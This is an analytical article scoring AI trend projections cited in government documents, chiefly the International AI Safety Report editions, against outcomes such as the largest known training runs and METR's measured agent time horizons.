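# How projections of AI trends cited in government documents have compared with outcomes

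## Which projections did officials cite, and where did they come from?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to guess what the technology will look like when a rule takes effect, which may be years after officials draft it. Since about 2022, they have based part of that guess on extrapolated trends, in which a researcher measures how fast a quantity has grown, assumes the growth will continue, and calculates its value at a later date. Recurring projections cover the computing power used to train the largest AI models, the efficiency of training methods, the number of models above a legal limit on computing power, the date when developers will run out of text to train on, and the length of task that an AI system can finish on its own.

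Many of these projections appear in one series of expert reports, which governments commissioned at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the series since it began. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2024), came out in May 2024. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), followed in January 2025, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. Several of the projections in the first two editions are for the end of 2026.

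### What the projections count

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of adjustable numbers. Training a model means repeatedly giving it data, comparing its prediction with the right answer, and adjusting the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. Researchers measure the arithmetic this requires in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication, and call the total for a model its training compute. Notable models of 2010 took about 10^15 FLOP to train on average, according to the interim edition. Inflection-2, the largest model of 2023 with a publicly reported figure, took 10^25 (ten trillion trillion).

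Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model trains on a very large body of text and other data. For example, given the first 500 words of an encyclopedia article, it has to predict the 501st. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics or code. They measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The training set for the original Transformer, the 2017 design that most language models still follow, held about two billion tokens. By 2023, the largest sets held over three trillion.

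Some laws use training compute as a rough sign of how capable, and so how risky, a model may be. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which they treat a model differently. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, had one at 10^26 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

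AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step work, such as programming, with little supervision. The usual measure of their ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task.

Nearly all of these quantities have grown exponentially, meaning by a roughly constant factor each year. Researchers state the growth rate either as that factor or as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year, so a doubling time of six months means 4x a year and one of ten months means about 2.3x. Over three years, those rates compound to 64x and about 12x, so a small disagreement about past growth can lead to a large one about the future.

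### Four kinds of official text

Official texts differ in how far a government stands behind the numbers in them.

Laws and rules commit a government more than its other documents do. Anyone who sets a threshold in one must have some notion of how many models will exceed it a few years later, though the threshold itself is not a forecast. Kumar and Manning wrote their paper to replace that notion with an estimate. They worried that a government that expects too few models may build too small a regulator or burden more companies than it meant to.

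Governments and intergovernmental organizations also produce their own analysis. The interim edition cites the International Energy Agency's projection that AI computation would need at least 70 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, roughly what Austria or Finland consumes. The 2026 edition includes four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stalled progress to acceleration. The scenarios describe future systems mostly in words, so little in them can be scored against outcomes.

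The Bletchley series is an expert report that governments commissioned, but the writers had full discretion over its content. The interim and January 2025 editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of any government that supported it. The 2026 disclaimer is slightly softer, stating that the text does not "necessarily" represent them. The interim edition looks official because it carries Crown copyright and a British government research number, and because 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations nominated its advisory panel. Panel members could record disagreements, but in the interim edition only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did so, over the report's negative tone and its coverage of societal impacts and human rights. Nobody on the panel recorded an objection to the projections.

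Last, a minister or civil servant may cite outside work, which lends it some authority but adds no evidence. Ministers from Britain, South Korea, France and India wrote forewords to the report's editions, praising them as a shared scientific basis for policy but repeating none of the projected numbers. Experts, not governments, projected a hundredfold rise in training compute, and they did so under a condition, in a document that governments paid for and recommended.

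### From research paper to official page

Two research groups supply most of the figures. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, is the main source for compute, data and model counts. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is the source for figures on AI agents.

The most widely cited figure is growth in training compute of about 4x a year. It goes back to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), whose team went on to found Epoch AI. The team estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems and fitted straight lines to the logarithms of those estimates. Compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months (4x a year) after that.

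The paper also reports slower growth for a small group of very large models, beginning with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute in this group doubled only about every ten months. They treated this result cautiously because the group had 16 members in the main analysis, its boundary was partly a matter of intuition, and the apparent slowdown could have been noise. Among models that set a new record for compute, growth was as fast after September 2015 as before. Earlier estimates varied even more. One 2018 analysis of 15 systems gave a doubling time of 3.4 months, and a 2021 follow-up gave more than two years.

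In May 2024 the interim edition cited the 2022 paper for two statements: that the average compute for training machine learning models doubles about every six months, and that the total compute used in training has risen about 4x a year since 2010. The executive summary applies the same 4x to "state-of-the-art AI models", although the trend was fitted to a broad sample of notable systems. That may well be sound, and the figure does not depend on the 2022 paper alone, because Kumar and Manning cite a 2024 analysis by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán that put growth at 4x to 5x a year. Still, average, total and frontier compute need not grow at the same rate, and the choice of which to compare can matter a lot. The interim edition compares the average notable model of 2010 with the largest disclosed model of 2023 and gets a ten-billion-fold increase, whereas a steady 4x a year over those thirteen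 years would give an increase of about 67-million-fold. The executive summary also omits a caveat, given in the body text, that there was too little data to tell whether the trend was changing in the 2020s.

The writers used the growth rate to project that, if recent trends continued, by the end of 2026 some models would use 40x to 100x the compute of the most compute-intensive models published in 2023. They did not show their calculation, but growth of 4x a year for three years gives 64x, and their range matches annual growth of 3.4x to 4.6x. The ten-month doubling time of the very large models would have given about 12x.

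The January 2025 edition replaced the range with a single figure. It kept the growth rate of 4x a year and projected "roughly 100x" by the end of 2026 and 10,000x by 2030. Growth of 4x a year takes 3.3 years to reach 100x, so the projection fits a count from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 better than one from the end of that year. The edition gave both baselines, GPT-4 in the body and "2023's most compute-intensive models" in the summary. A year later, Bengio and colleagues raised the growth rate to about 5x a year. The same chapter gave two figures for 2030, a 125-fold increase, which equals three years of growth at that rate, and a roughly 3,000-fold increase, which equals about five years.

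Other projections changed in similar ways when officials cited them. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), in its current text, revised in 2024, projects that training sets will match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train models on more data than is optimal for their size. The official editions give a single date instead of a range. According to the May 2024 edition, "some" believed that shortages of good online text could slow progress by 2030; according to the January 2025 edition, demand appeared to be growing fast enough to exhaust human-written internet text by then.

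In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR found that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend, they projected that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take a person a month, if their results carry over to real work. Bengio and colleagues applied the paper's seven-month doubling to an 80% success rate instead, and projected tasks of several days by 2030. The two projections do not conflict, since agents reach an 80% success rate only on much shorter tasks than those they complete half the time.

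Some of the researchers behind these projections also helped write the report that cited them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, who co-wrote the compute paper and the data paper, was in the writing group for the interim and January 2025 editions. Anson Ho, who also co-wrote both papers, and Sam Manning, who co-wrote the model-count forecast, were in the group for the two full editions, January 2025 and 2026. This overlap is not improper, since a report on AI trends would be odd without the people who measure them. But it means that agreement between an official edition and an Epoch AI paper is not independent evidence. Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to Epoch AI's database too, so a gap in that database would affect several projections at once.

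### The projections

The table lists the projections that include a number or a date. It omits the EU and US thresholds because they are limits, not forecasts. It includes the forecast of model counts, which came from outside government, because regulators could have used it. The mathematics forecast comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked experts how well AI would do on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

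| Document | Date | Quantity | Projected value | Deadline | Passed by December 5, 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim edition | May 2024 | Training compute, against the largest models of 2023 | 40x to 100x | End of 2026 | Due within weeks |
| Interim edition | May 2024 | Efficiency of training methods | 3x to 20x | End of 2026 | Due within weeks |
| Interim edition | May 2024 | Shortage of good online text | Could slow scaling | 2030 | No |
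| First full edition | January 2025 | Training compute, against the largest models of 2023 | About 100x; 10,000x | End of 2026; 2030 | Due within weeks; no |
| First full edition | January 2025 | Efficiency of training methods | About 27x | End of 2026 | Due within weeks |
| First full edition | January 2025 | Compute cost of pre-training the largest models | Over $1 billion | 2027 | No |
| First full edition | January 2025 | Human-written internet text | Exhausted | 2030 | No |
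| Villalobos and colleagues | 2022, revised 2024 | Training sets as large as the stock of public human text | Reached | 2026 to 2032 | Window now open |
| Kwa and colleagues | March 2025 | Software tasks that AI can automate | Many that take a person a month | Within 5 years | No |
| Kumar and Manning | April 2025 | Models above 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 | End of 2028 | No |
| Kumar and Manning | April 2025 | Models above 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 | End of 2028 | No |
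| Second full edition | February 2026 | Training compute, against current models | 125x; about 3,000x | 2030 | No |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | Software tasks at 80% success | Several hours; several days | 2027 (elsewhere 2027–2028); 2030 | No |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | Undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems solved (50% chance) | 55%; 75% | 2027; 2030 | No |

Almost every trend projection in the table is conditional. The official editions qualify their compute figures with "if recent trends continue" or similar words, and list data, chips, money and electricity as possible constraints. The January 2025 edition described continued growth at the current pace as likely feasible until 2030 and probably infeasible after that. A conditional projection can miss because the trend broke, which the condition allows for, or because the trend was measured wrongly to begin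 with.

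## How is a projection scored against what happened?

Suppose a researcher projects that some quantity will grow 4x a year for three years, to 64 times its starting value, and three years later it stands at 16 times. The factor error is the projected value divided by the actual one, so here it is 64/16 = 4. The time error converts that factor into years:

time error = ln(projected / actual) / ln(annual growth factor)

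In the example this is ln 4 / ln 4 = 1, so the projection was one year too fast. The researcher's curve reached 16x at the end of the second year, and the actual quantity reached it at the end of the third. A factor error below 1 gives a negative time error, which means the projection was too slow.

It is useful to state both errors because the same factor can correspond to very different delays. An error of 4x amounts to one year if the quantity grows 4x a year, two years if it doubles annually, and 14 months if it doubles every seven months, as the time horizon of AI agents did in METR's original data. A regulator needs the delay to decide when a rule should take effect and the factor to decide how many staff to hire.

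The formula uses the projected growth rate. Actual growth in the example was only about 2.5x a year (the cube root of 16), and using that rate gives a time error of 1.5 years. This is how much longer the quantity would take to reach 64x if it kept growing at the same rate. That can be useful to know, but it depends on a new extrapolation, so the projected rate is the better default.

Percentages work badly for scoring these projections because they make overestimates look larger than equivalent underestimates. A projection of 64x is 300% too high if the outcome is 16x, while a projection of 16x is only 75% too low if the outcome is 64x, though both are wrong by a factor of 4. The logarithm of the ratio of projection to outcome gives both errors the same size. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) lists this property among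 the measure's advantages, and *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024), an experiment on how well people read charts of very large value ranges, used the measure for the same reason.

Ranking AI projections by average percentage error would tend to favor the cautious ones whatever the outcome, because an underestimate of a positive quantity can never be off by more than 100%, whereas an overestimate has no limit. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true expected value. Another, the "pessimist", gave 0.05 every day and did about 18 times better by average percentage error.

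An error should also be reported with the length of the projection. A factor error of 4 after three years means that annual growth was off by a factor of about 1.6, while the same error after one year means it was off by the full factor of 4. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modeled the exponential trends of 53 technologies as a steady drift plus random shocks that partly persist, and derived a formula for how the spread of forecast errors grows over time. They tested the formula by forecasting from past dates using only the data available at the time. In their model, some error is expected even when the underlying trend is real, and larger errors are expected in longer forecasts.

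### Dates, ranges and open deadlines

If a projection gives a date for an event, its error is the time between that date and the actual one. Errors in projected test scores are better measured in percentage points than as factors, because scores cannot rise above 100% and so cannot keep growing exponentially.

A miss can look larger or smaller depending on whether it is measured in dates or values. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, projected that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score actually reached was 74.5%, a rise of less than a fifth of the projected gain. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project (2026) called progress on the test surprisingly slow. Yet *Checking in on AI-2027*, a commentary from autumn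 2025, judged overall progress to be only about a month behind the scenario's mid-2025 predictions.

If a projection is a range, it is scored by whether the outcome fell inside it and, if not, by how far the outcome fell from the nearer end. An outcome inside a wide range is weaker evidence of skill than one inside a narrow range. The interim edition's range for training efficiency, 3x to 20x, spans a factor of nearly 7, while its range for training compute, 40x to 100x, spans a factor of only 2.5.

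Some forecasters attach probabilities to their ranges. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest time horizon, at a 50% success rate, that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That makes 15 to 40 hours a 60% range. A forecaster is well calibrated if about six in ten of her 60% ranges contain the outcome, nine in ten of her 90% ranges, and so on. Nobody can judge calibration from one forecast, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses a 60% range four times in ten. Calibration does not apply to the official range of 40x to 100x, because that range carried no probability.

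Pass-or-fail grades also depend on how the grader treats near misses. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, made from 2018 to 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits count as half. Measuring how far each forecast missed is more informative than grading it either way.

Before the deadline, the best available test is to compare the pace so far with the pace needed. Halfway through the three-year example, the quantity should have reached 8x. If it has reached only 4x, it has grown at two-thirds of the projected pace (ln 4 / ln 8). To reach 64x on time, it would have to grow another 16x in the remaining 18 months, or about 6.3x a year, compared with 2.5x a year so far. The projection looks too fast, but it could still prove correct.

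The AI Futures Project graded its scenario this way in February 2026 and put progress on the quantitative predictions at roughly 65% of the projected pace. That figure is an average across categories of prediction. The mean across individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. Both are higher largely because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. In February, AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario projected, but by November this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which based its calculation on a new METR estimate for Anthropic.

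Projections that are too slow tend to be identified first. By March 2026, METR had estimated the time horizon of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Just one more doubling in the next ten months would bring that to Cotra's median forecast, and time horizons had been doubling almost twice a year, so Cotra declared her forecast much too conservative long before it came due. A projection can be scored as soon as the predicted event happens, but if the event is late, the projection stays open until its deadline passes. A tally of only settled cases will therefore include too many projections that were too slow. Listing the open projections too, marked as open and with their pace so far, corrects for this.

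### What a number without a range leaves out

A projection published without a range can be scored only on the direction and size of its miss. Two forecasters might both project 64x, though one thinks anything from 10x to 400x is plausible and the other would be surprised by anything outside 50x to 80x. An outcome of 16x would be unremarkable for the first but a serious failure for the second. If both publish only "64x", readers can't tell afterwards which forecaster was seriously wrong.

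Even the projected size is slightly ambiguous, because a single number may stand for different things. A forecaster who considers 16x, 64x and 256x equally likely has a median of 64x and a mean of 112x, and could honestly publish either. Gneiting argues that requesting "some" forecast and then scoring it with "some" measure is "not a meaningful endeavor". Forecasters should know in advance either the scoring rule or whether to give a mean, a median or something else. A phrase like "roughly 100x" doesn't specify the scoring rule or the kind of estimate.

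Scoring by factor error treats every projected number as a median, because the median minimizes the expected size of the logarithmic error. The time error is the same logarithm divided by a constant, so the median minimizes it too. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023), a critique of the scoring in a conflict-forecasting contest, warns against using several scores side by side unless they all reward the same kind of forecast, as these two do. But a forecaster who published her mean of 112x instead of her median would look too fast by a factor of 1.75, or about five months at 4x a year, even if the outcome exactly matched her median. Errors of that size deserve little weight when the projection came without a range.

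### Four difficulties

Total growth of 16x could have happened in two ways. Growth may have run at 4x a year for two years, as measured, and then stopped because chips ran short. Or it may have been 2.5x a year all along, and the researcher measured it wrongly. The factor error and time error are the same in both cases, but the conditional projection was sound only in the first.

Climate scientists have a way to separate errors in a model from errors in its assumptions. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections of global warming from models published since 1970. Each depended on the model's physics and on an assumption about future emissions. Ten of the 17 matched observed warming over time. Fourteen matched when the researchers compared warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the Earth's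 energy balance caused by emissions and other factors. Two well-known scenarios from 1988 projected too much warming but passed this second test, because the main error was in the assumed forcing.

A climate model links emissions to temperature through physics, so a scientist can put in the real emissions and test the rest of the projection. AI trend projections allow less of this. If compute keeps growing 4x a year, it will be 64x higher in three years simply by multiplication, so the projection can hardly be wrong as a conditional statement. The fair approach is to score the number as if it were unconditional, since someone planning for 2026 would have used it that way, and then to ask separately whether the trend changed or the researcher mismeasured it.

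A projection of "100x" means little without a starting point. The interim edition compared its 40x to 100x with the largest models published in 2023, but a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin gave the baseline as the most compute-intensive models "currently published". Because the edition came out in May 2024, that wording could move the starting point by five months, a factor of about 1.8 at a growth rate of 4x a year.

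The projection itself can also be ambiguous. The AI Futures Project had published a graph of projected time horizons that contained an error. By February 2026, AI agents were advancing at 0.66 times the pace shown by the curve on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the group's actual model. The projection was therefore either well ahead of events or almost exactly right, depending on the curve used. When two reasonable readings lead to different verdicts, it is more honest to report both scores.

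Developers often keep training compute secret, so outsiders must estimate it, and the uncertainty in the estimate carries over into the score. If the best guess in the invented example is 16x but the truth could be anywhere from 8x to 32x, the factor error is between 2 and 8, and the time error is between 6 and 18 months. If the truth could be as high as 100x, even the direction of the error is unknown.

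Published measurements can be nearly as uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Leaving out publicly available tasks, which METR (2026) considered a reasonable alternative, cut the estimate to just over seven hours. METR says its intervals often extend a factor of 2 in each direction, so a projected time horizon within a factor of 2 of the measured one is best counted as a match.

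The data used to score a projection can be revised later, so both ends of a comparison have to come from the same version, preferably the latest. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-measured 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks. Under the old estimates, the time horizon had grown from 5.4 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, or about 26x. The new estimates were 3.5 and 214 minutes, or about 61x. Combining the old figure for GPT-4 with the new one for GPT-5 would give about 40x, which matches neither series.

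The revision also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, which raises annual growth from about 4.6x to 6.9x. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the switch to the new data as one reason its forecasters moved their expected date for automated coding earlier. Growth rates may still be safer to score than levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the reanalysis kept METR's tasks, and METR's revision shows that changing the tasks can move the recent doubling time by more than 10%.

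Estimates of a projection's starting point can also change. After the AI Futures Project published its scenario, a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The group then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping research in early 2025. It told a reader that by late 2025 the boost had only reached the level at which the scenario had started. Part of that shortfall came from an error in the starting estimate, which a better forecast of growth could not have corrected.

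## Did the largest training runs grow as fast as projected?

As far as outsiders can tell, the largest training runs grew more slowly than projected. The largest known run used 10 to 24 times the compute of the leading models of 2023. The official projection for the end of 2026 was first 40 to 100 times, and later about 100 times. Under the interpretations closest to the official wording, both projections were about a year too fast. This finding is provisional because outsiders have had little data on the largest models since early 2025, and one undisclosed run could close most of the gap.

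### From multiples to FLOP

In May 2024 the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* projected that by the end of 2026 some models would use 40x to 100x the compute of "the most compute-intensive models published in 2023". In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* changed this to "roughly 100x" and projected 10,000x by 2030. Both editions reported growth of 4x a year, which compounds to 64x over three years.

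The projection depends mostly on the assumed growth rate, and earlier estimates of that rate would have led to very different results. The 2018 estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time implies that compute grows 11.5x a year, or about 1,500x over three years. At the doubling time of more than two years in the 2021 follow-up, compute would have less than tripled over the same three years.

To check these projections, we need to know how many FLOP developers used to train their 2023 models, which they mostly kept secret. Outsiders can estimate this by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chips sustained, and the length of the run. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10^14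 operations a second. If the chips sustained a third of that, the total is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, Epoch estimates 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP from hardware details and test scores.

Compute estimates based on test scores are rough. When Epoch tried the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If compute grows 4x a year, a twofold error in either of the figures being compared changes the time error by six months, so the decimals below deserve little weight.

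Using Epoch's figures, the May 2024 interim edition's range of 40x to 100x is 2 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, measured from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of 2023. The edition's chapter on capabilities instead measures from the largest models "currently published", but the range is the same because Epoch lists no larger model from the first months of 2024. In the January 2025 edition, 100x is 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP from the body text's GPT-4 baseline and 5 × 10^27 FLOP from the summary's baseline, which is consistent with Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

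### The largest known run

In September 2026, an Epoch AI summary still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table compares the projections with that figure and with a speculative figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model. Errors in time assume that training compute grows 4x a year. For the projection given as a range, the table measures the error from the end closer to the outcome.

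| Largest run | Baseline | Growth | Error of "roughly 100x" | Error of 40x to 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | GPT-4 | 24x | 1.0 years too fast | 0.4 years too fast |
| Grok 4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 10x | 1.7 years too fast | 1.0 years too fast |
| Speculative 2026 model | GPT-4 | 62x | 0.3 years too fast | Within range |
| Speculative 2026 model | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 26x | 1.0 years too fast | 0.3 years too fast |

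The May 2024 wording points to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and the January 2025 body text points to GPT-4. With Grok 4 as the outcome, both projections are off by about one year. Only the January 2025 summary has the larger error of 1.7 years.

The interim projection succeeded on one reading, which compares a published figure for 2023 with an outside estimate for 2025. Inflection-2, the largest model of 2023 whose developer published a figure, used 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 4 used an estimated 50 times that, which is within the projected range. A consistent comparison would allow estimates for both years, and Inflection-2 would then no longer be the largest model of 2023.

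The largest training runs were still ahead of the projected pace in February 2025, a month after the first full edition came out. xAI released Grok-3 that month, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 22 times that of GPT-4. GPT-4 had come out 23 months earlier, so compute had grown 5x a year, faster than the projected 4x. Grok 4 then raised the record by less than a tenth, while growth of 4x a year would have raised it about ninefold between February 2025 and September 2026. The report seems to have measured the trend well enough, but the trend then either stopped or continued out of public view.

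A doubling time of ten months would have given almost exactly the right totals for the end of 2026, at 12 times the compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra and about 23 times that of GPT-4. This is probably luck, because compute did not grow steadily at that slower rate. Grok-3 had already reached 22 times GPT-4's compute in early 2025.

The amount of compute used to train Grok 4 is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. At peak speed in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would perform about 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. To reach 5 × 10^26, they would have had to sustain 57% of that peak, which is high, unless xAI did part of the training in faster 8-bit arithmetic. At 35% of peak, the total would be about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the projections would be off by four more months.

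Epoch's September summary may also have been out of date about Grok 4. It listed New Carlisle, an Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest AI data center, but according to Epoch's own data, Meta's Prometheus site had become the largest in late May.

### Why the published trend is still 5x a year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on November 5, 2026, still reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. That growth rate is compatible with a record for the largest training run that has barely moved since early 2025, because the two are different measures.

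The 5x figure is the slope of a line fitted to nearly seven years of data, so a flat stretch at the end lowers it only a little. If compute had grown by exactly 5x a year from the start of 2020 to February 2025 and then not at all until September 2026, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced points on that path would still show growth of about 4x a year. That is the lower end of Epoch's 90% interval for the real trend, which runs from 4x to 6x.

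The points are also unevenly spaced. A model can affect the line only if someone has estimated its compute, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) notes in a footnote that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. If recent models are missing, the line mostly reflects the years before the apparent slowdown.

The trend also includes every model that was among the five largest when it was released, even if it was far below the record. On Epoch's list from mid-2025, the largest run after Grok-3 with a numerical estimate was Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about a third of Grok-3's compute. The top-five trend would keep rising as other companies caught up with xAI, even if no run set a new record.

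The 5x figure describes growth since 2020 fairly well, but it is poor evidence about growth since early 2025. An official who wants to know whether the largest runs are still growing needs the dates and sizes of the latest ones.

Training compute grew even more slowly among the best-performing models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Growth of 4x a year would have produced a 32-fold increase. This does not directly contradict the official projections, which were about the largest models. But it matters to readers who treated compute as a stand-in for capability, because capability kept rising despite the slower growth in compute.

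### Smaller runs from richer companies

Epoch concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. OpenAI had multiplied training compute by about 100 with each earlier whole-numbered generation of GPT. If it had done so again, GPT-5 would have used about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, almost exactly what the January 2025 edition projected for the end of 2026.

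Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute was used to train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI made a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's test scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated that the training run occupied 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 35% of peak speed, the run used between 1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1.6 to 8 times the first estimate. Epoch thought it had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP total, so the second estimate is more plausible. Even the top of that range would only match the compute used to train Grok 4.

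Epoch attributes the smaller GPT-5 to a change in where extra compute helped most. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason through problems, and tripling the small amount of post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling the large amount used for pre-training. Epoch roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. OpenAI could in principle have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and post-training data, and it faced pressure from competitors to release something soon.

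Chips were also in short supply. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. OpenAI would probably have had to commit about half its chips to such a run for three months, when it also needed them to serve users and run experiments. He thought this "would be pretty irresponsible" and did not expect a run of that size before 2027.

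Epoch did not expect the drop in training compute to last. It reasoned that post-training compute was growing so quickly that it would soon match pre-training compute, after which tripling it would roughly triple the total. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which topped Epoch's general capability index in September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. However, as GPT-5 showed, the size of a training run cannot be inferred from a high score.

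Meanwhile, the companies' total compute grew about as fast as the official editions had projected for single training runs. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's published figures on its electricity capacity that the company had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is growth of about 4x a year.

Most of this compute does not go into the runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The share for final runs was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. Shares of FLOP may differ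 from these shares of spending because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

A developer can use a very large model to write training data for a smaller one, and there is no agreed rule on whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the larger model's. Including it would raise the totals for some recent models, possibly by a lot. The official projections did not specify whether to include it.

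### Undisclosed runs

Several models released in 2026 may have used more training compute than Grok 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, speculated that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with around 10^27 FLOP. That would be 48 times GPT-4's compute, or 20 times Gemini 1.0 Ultra's. It would mean that You's forecast put the first run of that size too late.

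The table's figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP is based on assuming that 200,000 H100s run for three months in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. Each assumption is plausible for a leading developer in 2026, but none is confirmed for any particular model.

Greenblatt based his estimate on Anthropic's overall compute supply. This method works only if a developer puts a predictable share of its chips into its largest run. That share fell at OpenAI in 2025, when its compute roughly quadrupled but its new flagship used less training compute than the previous one. Because chip supply kept growing, an estimate based on it will tend to find that the trend continued, even if the company didn't use its chips for a larger run.

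For that reason, Grok 4 is the better basis for scoring the projections, though it sets only a minimum for the largest run, barring errors in the estimates. An undisclosed run may have been larger, so the official projections may have been less than a year too fast. If a developer trained a model with 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP this year and kept the figure secret, then the January 2025 projection, measured from the GPT-4 baseline, was right.

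### Enough hardware for 100x

A training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's was physically possible. By December 2025 the largest data center could complete more than 20 GPT-4-size runs each month, according to Lee (2025) in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, so it could have done 100 times GPT-4's training in under five months. The largest site is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, and has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 35% of peak speed, it could do 100 times GPT-4's training in about seven weeks, or 100 times Gemini 1.0 Ultra's in less than four months.

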